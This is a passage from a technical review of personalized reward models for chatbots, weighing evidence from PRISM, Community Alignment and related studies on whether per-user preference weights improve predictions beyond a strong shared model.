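Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding, often 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model computes from the prompt and response. The matrix $V$ has $K$ columns, one for each learned component. Multiplying the embedding by $V$ gives $K$ scores, which the user's weights $w_u$ combine into one reward. The components serve as preference axes, but they come from training and have no names.

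All users share the matrix $V$, and only the weights $w_u$ are personal, so this model needs much less data than a separate linear model for each user. Separate models for 1,000 users would need about 4.1 million weights. With eight components, the shared matrix has 32,768 numbers and the users have 8,000 weights in total. Movie recommendation systems similarly use other viewers' ratings to help predict a viewer's own.

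Suppose a model has already learned two components, detail and warmth, and a new user's weights on them are $t$ and $1-t$. The user picks a response that scores 2 points higher on detail and 1 point lower on warmth than the alternative. Its weighted lead is $2t - (1-t) = 3t - 1$, so the choice suggests that $t$ is above 1/3. The user then rejects a response that scores 1 point higher on detail and 2 points lower on warmth than the alternative. Its lead is $3t - 2$, which suggests that $t$ is below 2/3. Together, the two choices rule out two-thirds of the possible values of $t$, though real choices are noisy, so a confident estimate requires more of them. Two choices would provide almost no information about the user's weights if the model had to estimate 4,096 of them separately.

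Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that finding a new user's weights is also computationally easy. Once $V$ is fixed, the problem is an ordinary logistic regression, which computers solve reliably.

Some theory supports the saving in data. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a related model in which people like responses close to a personal ideal point, and each ideal point is a mixture of $K$ shared prototypes. They prove that, with enough users, the number of choices each person must make grows with $K$ instead of with the embedding length, $D$. The number of users needed is on the order of $D^2$, which is about 17 million for embeddings of 4,096 numbers. No public preference dataset comes close, so the theorem is better read as an account of how data needs grow than as a guarantee for existing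 datasets.

Personal weights can help more when people disagree more. If everyone prefers the same responses, personal weights only add more numbers to estimate. Researchers who simulate users choose how much those users disagree, so a large gain with simulated users shows that a method works when tastes differ, but it is little evidence of how much real users' tastes differ.

### Real and simulated users in the published tests

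The main methods differ in how they find the shared components. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula above directly, with personal weights that can't be negative and must add up to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also learns the components from choices, then picks the questions for each new user that should reveal the most about their weights. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one and uses the directions in which these differences vary most as the components.

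| Method | Users in the main tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Real: 1,286 PRISM participants and 40 raters of summaries. Simulated: 2,000 users | 71.0% pairwise accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for one shared model |
| PAL | Simulated for text, real for images | 91.6% accuracy for new users' choices between summaries, compared with 55.4% for a model without personalization |
| Reward factorization | Simulated when learning the components, 28 real volunteers in the final test | Personalized answers won 67% of comparisons with default GPT-4o |
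| Principal components | None: benchmark categories take the place of users | 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for one shared score |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Simulated | About 70% accuracy after ten choices from each new user |

PAL's result on summaries looks very strong because the users disagreed in such a simple way. The dataset's labels were based on summary length. Most users always favored longer summaries, and the rest favored shorter ones, so ten choices were enough to tell which group a new user belonged to. On real people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL was about 2 percentage points more accurate than an earlier model, but Chen and colleagues report that a single prototype for everyone could also beat earlier models. They suspect that strict instructions had made the raters' choices more alike.

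Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained an ordinary reward model on pooled choices and then personalized only its last layer, which did no better than leaving the model unchanged. This result is useful even though the users were simulated, because it suggests that training without regard to who made each choice had discarded the features on which users differed. A second experiment used existing reward models in place of simulated users. These models reflect the average opinions of real groups and tend to agree, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Personalization matched or beat the shared model in most of these tests, but ordinary data would contain many more pairs on which people agree.

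The principal-component study used benchmark categories, such as humor or scientific rigor, in place of users. Luo and colleagues used five examples from a category to weight 100 components, then tested the result on the rest of that category. For the smaller of two reward models, this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. A person's preferences are also more complex than a single category, since someone who enjoys humor still wants correct answers and may enjoy humor only in some conversations.

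The reward-factorization study is the only one of the five that asked people to judge personalized answers. Each of its 28 volunteers chose between two answers 30 times. The method learned from the first 15 choices, and in the other 15 the volunteers compared its answers with default GPT-4o's. Its win rate was 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 of these comparisons were independent, so some volunteers may have benefited much more than others.

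This is evidence that people liked the steered answers, but it doesn't show that they liked them because the steering used their own weights. The learned components resembled "informal vs. formal" and "conciseness vs. elaborateness", and most volunteers may have wanted a shift in the same direction. Comparing each personalized answer with one steered by another volunteer's weights would have tested whether the personal weights mattered.

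Shenfeld and colleagues also report large gains on PRISM, but for choices simulated by language models. Their method needs many people to judge the same responses, and PRISM doesn't include such judgments, so they had language models play the participants and generate 50 preferences per prompt.

LoRe's 71.0% is the strongest published accuracy on real users' choices between chatbot responses. The gain is surprisingly large given that LoRe had, on average, fewer than four training examples per person. For the 40 summary raters, who supplied more data, the gain over a shared model was smaller, from 63.7% to 66.5%.

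### The reported bug in LoRe

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that a bug affected LoRe's published accuracies. The code released with LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses appeared with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. Testing on held-out choices didn't expose the problem because the test data had the same flaw.

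When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. They also found an error in the code, which pulled the learned components toward an internal column of the network instead of the direction that the pretrained model uses to compute its score.

The explanation for the published figures rests on private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, and it doesn't fully fit the numbers. They reported 71.0% on PRISM in April 2025, well below 98%. A shared model trained on the same files should also have been able to detect the brackets, but they reported only 62.5% for that model. The original experiments may have used somewhat different files or settings from the released code. It is worth looking for a corrected version of LoRe before relying on the 71.0%.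 Until there is a result on clean data, the figure is weak evidence for personal weights.

### Removing the personal terms

Reward Basis Decomposition, or RBD, uses the same formula as LoRe but splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u.$$

The first part, $\bar{w}$, is the same for everyone, and multiplying it by $V$ gives the shared direction of the reward model. The second part, $\delta_u$, is the personal term. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, so the change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contributed.

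Separate penalties keep the shared and personal parts from growing too large. Unlike LoRe's weights, RBD's can be negative, so the model can represent two users with opposite preferences even if it has only one component. The individual components have no fixed meaning, because many choices of $V$ and the weights give identical predictions. The researchers therefore interpret only the combined directions, such as $V\bar{w}$.

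The Community Alignment experiment used 200 annotators, sampled from those with at least 50 usable comparisons in English. They had a median of 225 comparisons each. The test data consisted of whole conversation turns held out of training, so that closely related pairs wouldn't appear in both the training and test data. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices correctly, and RBD raised this to about 67%.

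Nearly all of that improvement came from the shared direction. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal terms still produced no gain when the researchers weakened or removed the penalty on them, or when they looked only at the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

The number of components made little difference either. RBD with one component and RBD with 20 were both about 3 points better than the pretrained model. The shared part always combines the components into one direction, so extra components can help only through the personal terms. We therefore can't infer from these results how many axes users need.

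On the same corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones. A model with enough adjustable numbers can easily fit past choices almost perfectly, as Cover's counts of what weights can reproduce suggest. RBD's penalties prevented most of this memorization. The researchers had tuned those penalties on separate validation data, which gave RBD some advantage over LoRe's standard procedure.

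Fitting personal terms did not improve predictions for new users. This should have been the best case for a low-rank model, because in principle it needs only a few choices to estimate a new user's personal term. The researchers fitted $V$ and the shared direction on 140 annotators, then learned only a personal term for each of 60 others. The shared direction alone, which treats every user as average, predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices. Adding personal terms learned from 5 choices lowered that to 65.4%. Accuracy was 65.5% with 10 choices, 66.3% with 25, and 66.1% with 50.

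The result on PRISM was similar. The researchers fitted RBD to 1,029 participants and tested it on 15,754 held-out pairs. The pretrained model was right 59.0% of the time, and the shared direction 63.3%. A participant's own direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen participant's did. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person as the Community Alignment sample, so a null result there is less surprising.

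Limited data is less likely to explain the Community Alignment result. Many annotators made hundreds of choices, and the dataset's designers asked for contrasting responses to make people's values easier to detect.

The shared direction may not describe what people want outside the dataset it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted it separately to two halves of a larger group of 941 annotators, each half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. But a shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, worse than the pretrained model's 63.6% on the same test. People within one dataset may seem to have similar preferences partly because they saw similar kinds of responses.

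The shared direction doesn't correspond closely to familiar axes either. The researchers measured its cosine similarity with 11 named concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The highest value was 0.077, for confidence. Helpfulness scored 0.065, and safety's score was indistinguishable from that of a random direction. These values also depend on which language model wrote the examples that define a concept. When the researchers switched models, the direction for "repetition" partly reversed. A developer who wanted to turn the shared direction into a few sliders would have difficulty labeling them.

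### Could the method have found personal tastes?

A null result is informative only if the method can detect personal differences when they exist. To test this, the researchers planted differences in two positive controls and checked whether RBD recovered them.

In the first, they invented 60 users with different likes and dislikes across ten concepts and had all of them judge responses from the same pool. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the response pairs. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

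The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers split the participants into two artificial groups with opposite preferences along one direction, and altered the embeddings so that every pair differed clearly in that direction. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Each participant had about as much data as in the original dataset, so the small number of choices doesn't by itself make personal tastes impossible to recover.

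But the planted preference was very strong. The injected difference was half as large as the typical total difference between two PRISM responses. If two responses differed equally in all 4,096 dimensions, their difference in each dimension would be 1/64 of the total, and the injected difference would be about 32 times as large as that. Real embeddings don't differ equally in every dimension, so some real preferences may be easier to detect than this comparison suggests. Still, real users rarely split into two camps that disagree about every pair.

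The controls therefore rule out a basic failure of the method. They also make very strong, widespread personal differences unlikely, if those differences follow a fixed direction in these embeddings. They can't rule out preferences that are weaker, matter in only a few comparisons, or change with the request. The embeddings may also miss some of what people care about. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* states the first of these limits and reports that its method matched only about half of even the invented users to the right planted tastes.

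### Describing users in words

Unlike fixed weights, a short text summary of a user can describe preferences that depend on the request, such as "prefers concise answers, but wants several perspectives on politics". *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method that learns to write such summaries.

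PLUS trains two language models together. The first reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a summary. The second reads the summary and predicts which of two new responses the user will prefer. The first model gets a higher reward when the prediction is good, so it gradually learns to write summaries that improve the second model's predictions.

On PRISM, PLUS used three past examples per user. It was trained on 1,000 participants, then tested on new conversations by the same people and on 308 people who were not in the training data. All the models in the table predict choices using the same small language model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

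| Reward model | Known users, new conversations | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared score | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Shared scores that include their uncertainty | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| A learned list of numbers for each user | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| The user's past choices in the prompt | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summaries by an untrained summarizer | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's survey answers in the prompt | 62.6% | 62.3% |

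For known users, PLUS beat the ordinary shared model by 3.1 points. This is weaker evidence against RBD than that gap suggests, because the best model without personalization, which includes uncertainty, was only 1.1 points behind PLUS. The test set had about 1,000 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. For new users, both models without personalization beat PLUS. Nam and colleagues suggest that predicting the majority's choice works well for most new users, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of people in it.

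An improvement over a weak shared model may come from learning what most people like, which a stronger shared model would already capture. RBD's shared direction reached 63.3% on PRISM with embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The studies used different test sets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a better shared model seems to do about as well as PLUS without any information about the user.

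Results with larger models point in the same direction. Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 to predict participants' choices, with and without the summaries:

| Choices to predict | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, conversations about values | 65.7% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Known users, controversial subjects | 52.2% | 73.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
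| New users | 65.9% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The summaries helped GPT-4o a lot, especially on controversial subjects. They helped GPT-4.1 by about 3 points for known users and not at all for new ones. If the summaries mainly supplied information about individuals, a better judge should still have benefited from them. Some are quite general, such as one stating that the user prefers detailed, balanced answers that avoid definitive statements under uncertainty. Many PRISM participants would probably like such answers, and GPT-4.1 may already have predicted this preference without a summary. Giving each judge another participant's summary would test whether the gains depend on information about the individual, just as RBD tested each user's direction against someone else's.

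PLUS also reports that GPT-4o with a summary won 72% of comparisons against GPT-4o without one. A reward model picked the winners, based on the priorities participants had stated in the survey. The same kind of model correctly predicted only about 62% of participants' actual choices, so the 72% win rate is weak evidence of which responses participants would have chosen themselves.

PLUS works much better with simulated users. When some users valued helpfulness and others honesty, it predicted 69.4% of choices correctly, compared with 58.1% for a shared model. When some users always preferred to hear about cats and others always about dogs, it predicted nearly every choice correctly. As with PAL, the gain was large when the researchers had built a large disagreement between users into the data.

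### Why one formatting preference can still matter

The null result for whole sets of personal weights is compatible with the finding that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Inaccurate weights for features on which people mostly agree can cancel out the gain from an accurate weight for one divisive feature.

Movva and colleagues estimated that personal weights on paragraphs versus lists have a standard deviation of 0.42. If a model gives everyone the average weight, the mean squared error in those weights is $0.42^2$, or about 0.18. If it instead estimates each person's weight from a modest number of choices, with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), the error falls by about half, to $0.3^2$, or 0.09.

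Users' weights on direct, practical suggestions vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Using the average weight for everyone gives an error of about 0.05, while estimating personal weights raises it to 0.09. Personalizing this feature makes predictions worse because the estimates are noisier than the differences between users. If the features matter equally often, two like this are enough to cancel the gain from personalizing the weight on formatting.

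A penalty on personal terms can reduce noise by pulling uncertain weights toward the average. But RBD applies the same penalty strength to all personal terms, so a penalty strong enough to suppress noise on features people agree about will also suppress some of the real differences in their formatting preferences.

The gain from formatting would also be small in the measure that RBD uses. Only 16% of response pairs in Community Alignment differ in formatting. If 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, a personal weight can reverse the formatting preference in about 3% of all comparisons. If knowing those annotators' taste perfectly raised accuracy on these comparisons from 45% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Weights estimated from real choices would achieve only part of that gain, and RBD's results varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

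The formatting test reported AUC, which can improve even when pairwise accuracy doesn't. If a model lowers its estimate that someone will choose the list from 80% to 55%, it still predicts the list, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But the new estimate may rank that comparison more accurately relative to the others, which would raise AUC. The two studies also selected different annotators.

A direct test would be to fit a personal weight on formatting alone for each of RBD's 200 annotators and score the predictions on the same held-out pairs. If this improved predictions although the full set of personal weights did not, the problem would be estimating too many weights at once. If it didn't, formatting may affect too few choices to noticeably change average accuracy, even though it matters to the people who dislike lists. Developers working with similar data would be safer putting most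 of their effort into the shared reward model and personalizing only the few features on which users clearly disagree.

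## What PRISM participants said they wanted and what they rated highly

A developer can also ask users for their weights, for example with sliders on a settings page, instead of estimating them from choices. This works only if the importance people give to a named quality, such as safety, matches how strongly that quality affects their judgment of actual responses. The scorer behind the slider also has to measure what people mean by the name.

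PRISM participants rated the importance of seven attributes before they saw any responses, so we can test both assumptions against their later ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues compared the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of opening responses. The priorities partly predicted which models people rated highly, but predicted very little about how people weighed response length, the text feature most strongly associated with the ratings.

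### Comparing answers to the same message

Most participants said that nearly everything mattered, with average importance close to 90 out of 100 for helpfulness, factuality and fluency. A developer can't learn much about trade-offs from someone who rates everything at 90, so Chen and colleagues worked mainly with relative priorities, which measure how far each attribute's rating is above or below the person's own average. Thirty-three participants gave all seven attributes the same rating and so had no relative priorities.

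The researchers then computed twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven of these to approximate the survey's attributes and added five that the survey never asked about. Their model relates the rating $R_j$ of response $j$ to its scores on the twelve features, $x_{1j}$ to $x_{12,j}$:

$$R_j = A + \beta_1 x_{1j} + \cdots + \beta_{12}\, x_{12,j} + M_j + P_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

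The term $A$ has a separate value for each conversation and accounts for everything the responses in it share, including the subject and the participant's generosity. If one person rates four answers 90, 85, 80 and 60 and another rates them 50, 45, 40 and 20, the two sets of ratings are equivalent after adjusting for $A$. The terms $M_j$ and $P_j$ adjust for which of the 21 models wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. The estimated effect of length is therefore not inflated merely because the better models write longer answers.

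Each weight $\beta_k$ gives the change in rating that goes with one standard deviation more of a feature, compared with other answers to the same message:

| Survey attribute | Average stated importance | Feature of the text | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factuality | 89 | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
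| Fluency | 87 | Few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented turns of dialogue | +1.58 |
| Safety | 81 | Phrases that urge caution | +0.05 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76 | Phrases such as "others argue" | +0.65 |
| Creativity | 70 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Fit with the person's values | 54 | Similarity to the person's self-description | +0.83 |
| Not in the survey | | Length | **+5.56** |
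| Not in the survey | | Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Not in the survey | | Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Not in the survey | | Praise or validation of the user | +0.09 |
| Not in the survey | | Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

PRISM's 50-word instruction kept the median response to 57 words, so participants mostly chose among short answers, and the effect of length doesn't show that people want essays. A longer answer in that range often has room for one more fact or example. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, though the density of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to perceived factuality. The effect of length may therefore partly reflect how much substance the answers had.

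In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, length, relevance, coherence and refusals affected ratings in the same directions as in the opening turn, but less strongly. The opening-turn weights predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, modestly better than guessing.

### What the features leave unexplained

Which model wrote a response and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variance in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven survey-based features raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. So five simple properties that the survey omitted explained at least as much of the variance as the text measures of everything it covered.

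Most of the explained variance comes from model identity. Some models were better liked for reasons that the twelve features don't capture, such as being right more often. This suggests that the list leaves out features many participants valued.

Some shared preferences may also be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judged texts by lists of written criteria with models trained directly on the texts and people's verdicts. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference that the directly trained models could predict. The share was lower in creative writing and peer review. None of the paper's 42 tasks involved rating chatbot answers, but many PRISM conversations also concerned matters of judgment, where a list of named axes could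 miss something that most readers recognize.

Noise accounts for another part of the remaining 74.4%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs of ratings in which a PRISM participant had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

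Another participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model twice, giving it scores of 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. No fixed set of weights would predict such a change, even though it isn't a mistake in using the slider.

These examples probably overstate the noise that matters for comparing answers. A greeting may deserve a high rating when the other answers are poor and a lower one when they are good, and a shift that affects every rating in a conversation does not affect the analysis by Chen and colleagues. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues give an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, although four-fifths of those pairs differed by less than 15.

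*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people repeat their choices when comparing answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better.

If we ignore ties, 68% agreement limits how accurately a model can predict choices. If every pair were equally uncertain, a person would choose one answer with 80% probability, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A model that always predicted the more likely choice would then be right 80% of the time. If some pairs were certain and the others were coin flips, the same model would be right only 68% of the time. The 68% agreement figure comes from ten participants and a different kind of response pair, so this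 is only a rough guide to PRISM. But it suggests that an accuracy in the high 60s may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

Participants who gave an attribute a higher priority did not reward it more in their ratings, on average across the seven text features designed to match the survey. Helpfulness was the one fairly clear exception, because participants who rated it as more important also gave more weight to relevance.

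Chen and colleagues checked whether they had measured the right things before concluding that people don't know what they want. They compared three measures of each attribute. The table describes the three measures for safety and gives each measure's average result across all seven attributes. Each result is the number of extra rating points associated with a higher relative priority, first with each measure tested separately and then with all three in the same model.

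| Measure | How it works for safety | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed text feature | Counts phrases that urge caution | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fitted combination | Weights all twelve features by how well they predict perceived safety | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model profile | Averages how safe other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who prioritized safety gave relatively high ratings to models that other people found safe, but they did not favor responses with more warnings. The gap between the profiles and the designed features appeared in all 50 random splits of the participants, where one half was used to build the profiles and the other to test them. The fitted combinations fell between the two, but the data couldn't clearly distinguish them from either.

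General quality could also explain the match. People who found a model safe usually also found it helpful and fluent, and the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92. When Chen and colleagues removed this shared quality, a smaller match with stated priorities remained. They also paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as safety with creativity, and the average match fell to about zero. The priorities therefore contain some information about specific attributes.

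The match between what participants said they wanted and what they rated highly was strongest for helpfulness and fluency. It was too weak to distinguish from zero for creativity and fit with the person's values, where personal sliders might seem most useful.

The text features did so badly because most of them hardly measured what participants perceived. Phrases that urge caution had no positive association with perceived safety, and relevance to the prompt had almost none with perceived helpfulness. Lists and headings predicted perceived helpfulness better than relevance did, although the survey never mentioned formatting.

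Averaging also favors the profiles, because each one combines many people's judgments of a model, which smooths out individual errors. The fitted combinations, by contrast, predicted new perceptions only weakly. Chen and colleagues therefore can't tell whether people think about their priorities in abstract terms or whether the profiles are more reliable measurements. The comparison was also exploratory and was added to their original analysis plan.

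A safety slider that relied on a detector of cautious language would give people more warnings, which apparently isn't what they mean when they call safety important. A scorer trained on their own judgments of safety might come closer. But the profiles describe whole models, so their success doesn't show that such a scorer could rank two answers from the same model.

Participants' explanations of particular choices followed the same pattern. People who said they chose a response because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful, but measured differences between the responses did little to predict their explanations. Kirk and colleagues had found that these explanations correlated only weakly with the priorities participants gave in the survey. Participants gave their explanations and attribute ratings together, after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from shared wording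 or from justifying a choice they had already made.

### Asking for shorter answers

Participants could also comment after each conversation, and some mentioned the length of answers, which the survey had left out. Chen and colleagues searched the comments with a set of rules and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer ones.

These requests did correlate with the weight on length. The estimated weight, which averaged 5.56 rating points, was about 1.2 points lower for a participant who had asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations. People who had asked for longer answers gave length more weight. The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so in principle a developer could have used those comments to predict later ratings. Relative priorities from the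 survey added no detectable information about this weight.

Oddly, participants' requests had no clear relation to their ratings in the conversations that prompted them. These requests may depend heavily on the answers the person has just seen. If all four are too brief, someone may ask for more detail, but their ratings can't show that preference because there was no detailed answer to rate highly.

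An independent coder read a sample of the comments and found that the search rules also missed about four-fifths of the requests for shorter or longer answers, while roughly a quarter of the comments they flagged were false alarms. The size of the association is therefore uncertain. Still, asking people whether they want shorter answers looks more promising than asking how important helpfulness is, because developers can change answer length directly. The evidence for formatting is weaker. People who mentioned it seemed to give lists and headings more weight, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

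### Stable tastes and changing requests

To find out how much people's weights really differ, Chen and colleagues allowed each weight to vary in two ways:

$$\beta_{k,ic} = \beta_k + u_{ki} + v_{kc}.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the average weight on feature $k$, $u_{ki}$ is participant $i$'s stable departure from it, and $v_{kc}$ is a further departure in conversation $c$. The researchers divided each rating by the typical spread of that participant's ratings, so that people who use the whole slider don't appear to have stronger tastes. On this scale the average weight on length is 0.23. The table gives the standard deviations of the two departures for the five features with clear evidence of stable differences, and for relevance:

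| Feature | Between people | Between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Participants differ widely over length. If their weights on length follow a bell curve, as assumed in the model, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter answer, all else being equal. Many others would care about length only slightly.

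For 10 of the 12 features, weights varied at least as much across one person's conversations as between people. Relevance was the extreme case, with no sign that some participants consistently cared about it less than others. Preferences about lists and headings differed consistently between people and barely changed from one conversation to the next. This agrees with the Community Alignment evidence that formatting is a good candidate for a personal setting.

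Some of the changes between conversations were predictable. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and refusals lost fewer points. Length also counted for more when the prompt was longer, so a person who habitually writes long prompts could seem to have a stable taste for long answers. Chen and colleagues checked for this, and the stable differences between people over length barely changed.

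The evidence for stable personal differences depends on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero. However, simulations support the model's result. None of 100 datasets simulated without personal differences over length produced evidence nearly as strong as the real data did.

### Why six conversations are not enough

A short conversation history can be too little to measure a real preference. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights separately in each half. If the estimates were reliable, people with a high weight on length in one half would also have a high weight on it in the other. The average correlation between halves across the twelve features was only 0.021.

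This is consistent with the finding of stable differences. When the researchers simulated people whose tastes differed as much as the model estimated, the correlation for length was 0.044. Doubling those differences raised it only to 0.133.

The figure of 0.044 also gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. A correlation between two equally reliable estimates is the share of their variance that comes from real differences:

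$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's true weights and $e$ is the typical error. With $r = 0.044$, the error is about 4.7 times as large as the true differences. The true weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.17, so an estimate from three conversations is typically off by about 0.8.

More conversations reduce the error. If all conversations are equally informative, the share of the variance that comes from real differences is about $n/(n+65)$ after $n$ conversations. This share is 8% after six conversations, 50% after 65 and 80% after 260.

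Suppose a participant's six conversations suggest a weight of −0.40, a strong preference for short answers. Since only 8% of the variation in such estimates reflects real differences between participants, the best guess is 8% of the way from the average of 0.23 to −0.40, or about 0.18. The model still predicts that this person will prefer longer answers, and hardly any of its predictions change.

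The required number would fall if the candidate answers differed more in length, so a product could learn this preference faster by occasionally showing a short answer next to a long one.

### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested whether any personal information improved predictions. For each participant with at least four conversations, they predicted how that person would rank the responses in a conversation left out of the training data. A single model shared across participants ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly using the features, which language model wrote each response, and where the response appeared on the screen.

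| Change to the shared model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add requests and other comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's own description of what they want from an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to the model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
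| Add personal weights on the features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to the text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Replace it with a more flexible shared model | **+1.11** | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the most helpful personal information corrected about one prediction in 770, and because there were a dozen comparisons, even that gain could be luck. The more flexible shared model corrected about one in 90 without using any information about the individual. Reward Basis Decomposition also found nearly all of its improvement in the shared part of the model.

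Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the ratings themselves. Pairwise accuracy doesn't capture this improvement when the predicted order stays the same. Neither measure shows whether people like a model trained on their own ratings. *PRISM-X* tested this by bringing back 530 of the participants.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports larger gains from another method. Its personalized reward model predicted 65.3% of PRISM choices using each user's own examples, and 67.5% when it also used 50 user prototypes. On Chatbot Arena data, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one example per user to 72.7% with three. These results suggest that 0.13 points may not be the limit for every method. However, every version received some personal information, so the comparisons don't show how much that information adds to a strong shared model. The 59.8% is low enough that a shared model might have beaten it.

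### Sixty readers with a hundred choices each

If short histories are the main obstacle, personal weights should work better with more choices from each person, especially on a subject where tastes differ. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected such data for creative writing in *LiteraryTaste*. Sixty people answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose between the two excerpts in each of 100 pairs. The excerpts were about 150 words long and came from classic and modern fiction, poetry, online stories and language models.

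Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The average Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.14. But readers did share some preferences, since all but six liked the texts by language models at least as often as those by human writers.

Chung and colleagues trained a separate small language model on 90 of each reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. They report 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model that predicted the majority's choice. But they tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If ten models guessed independently at random on ten pairs, the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the 75.8% is still unreliable. The majority model was scored on test sets of about 200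 pairs, where picking the best round helps much less.

Results that avoid this problem are lower. Logistic regression on the texts' embeddings reached 62.4% when fitted separately to each reader. A logistic regression fitted to many readers at once, with their survey answers included, reached 55.1%. The comparison seems to favor personal weights by a wide margin.

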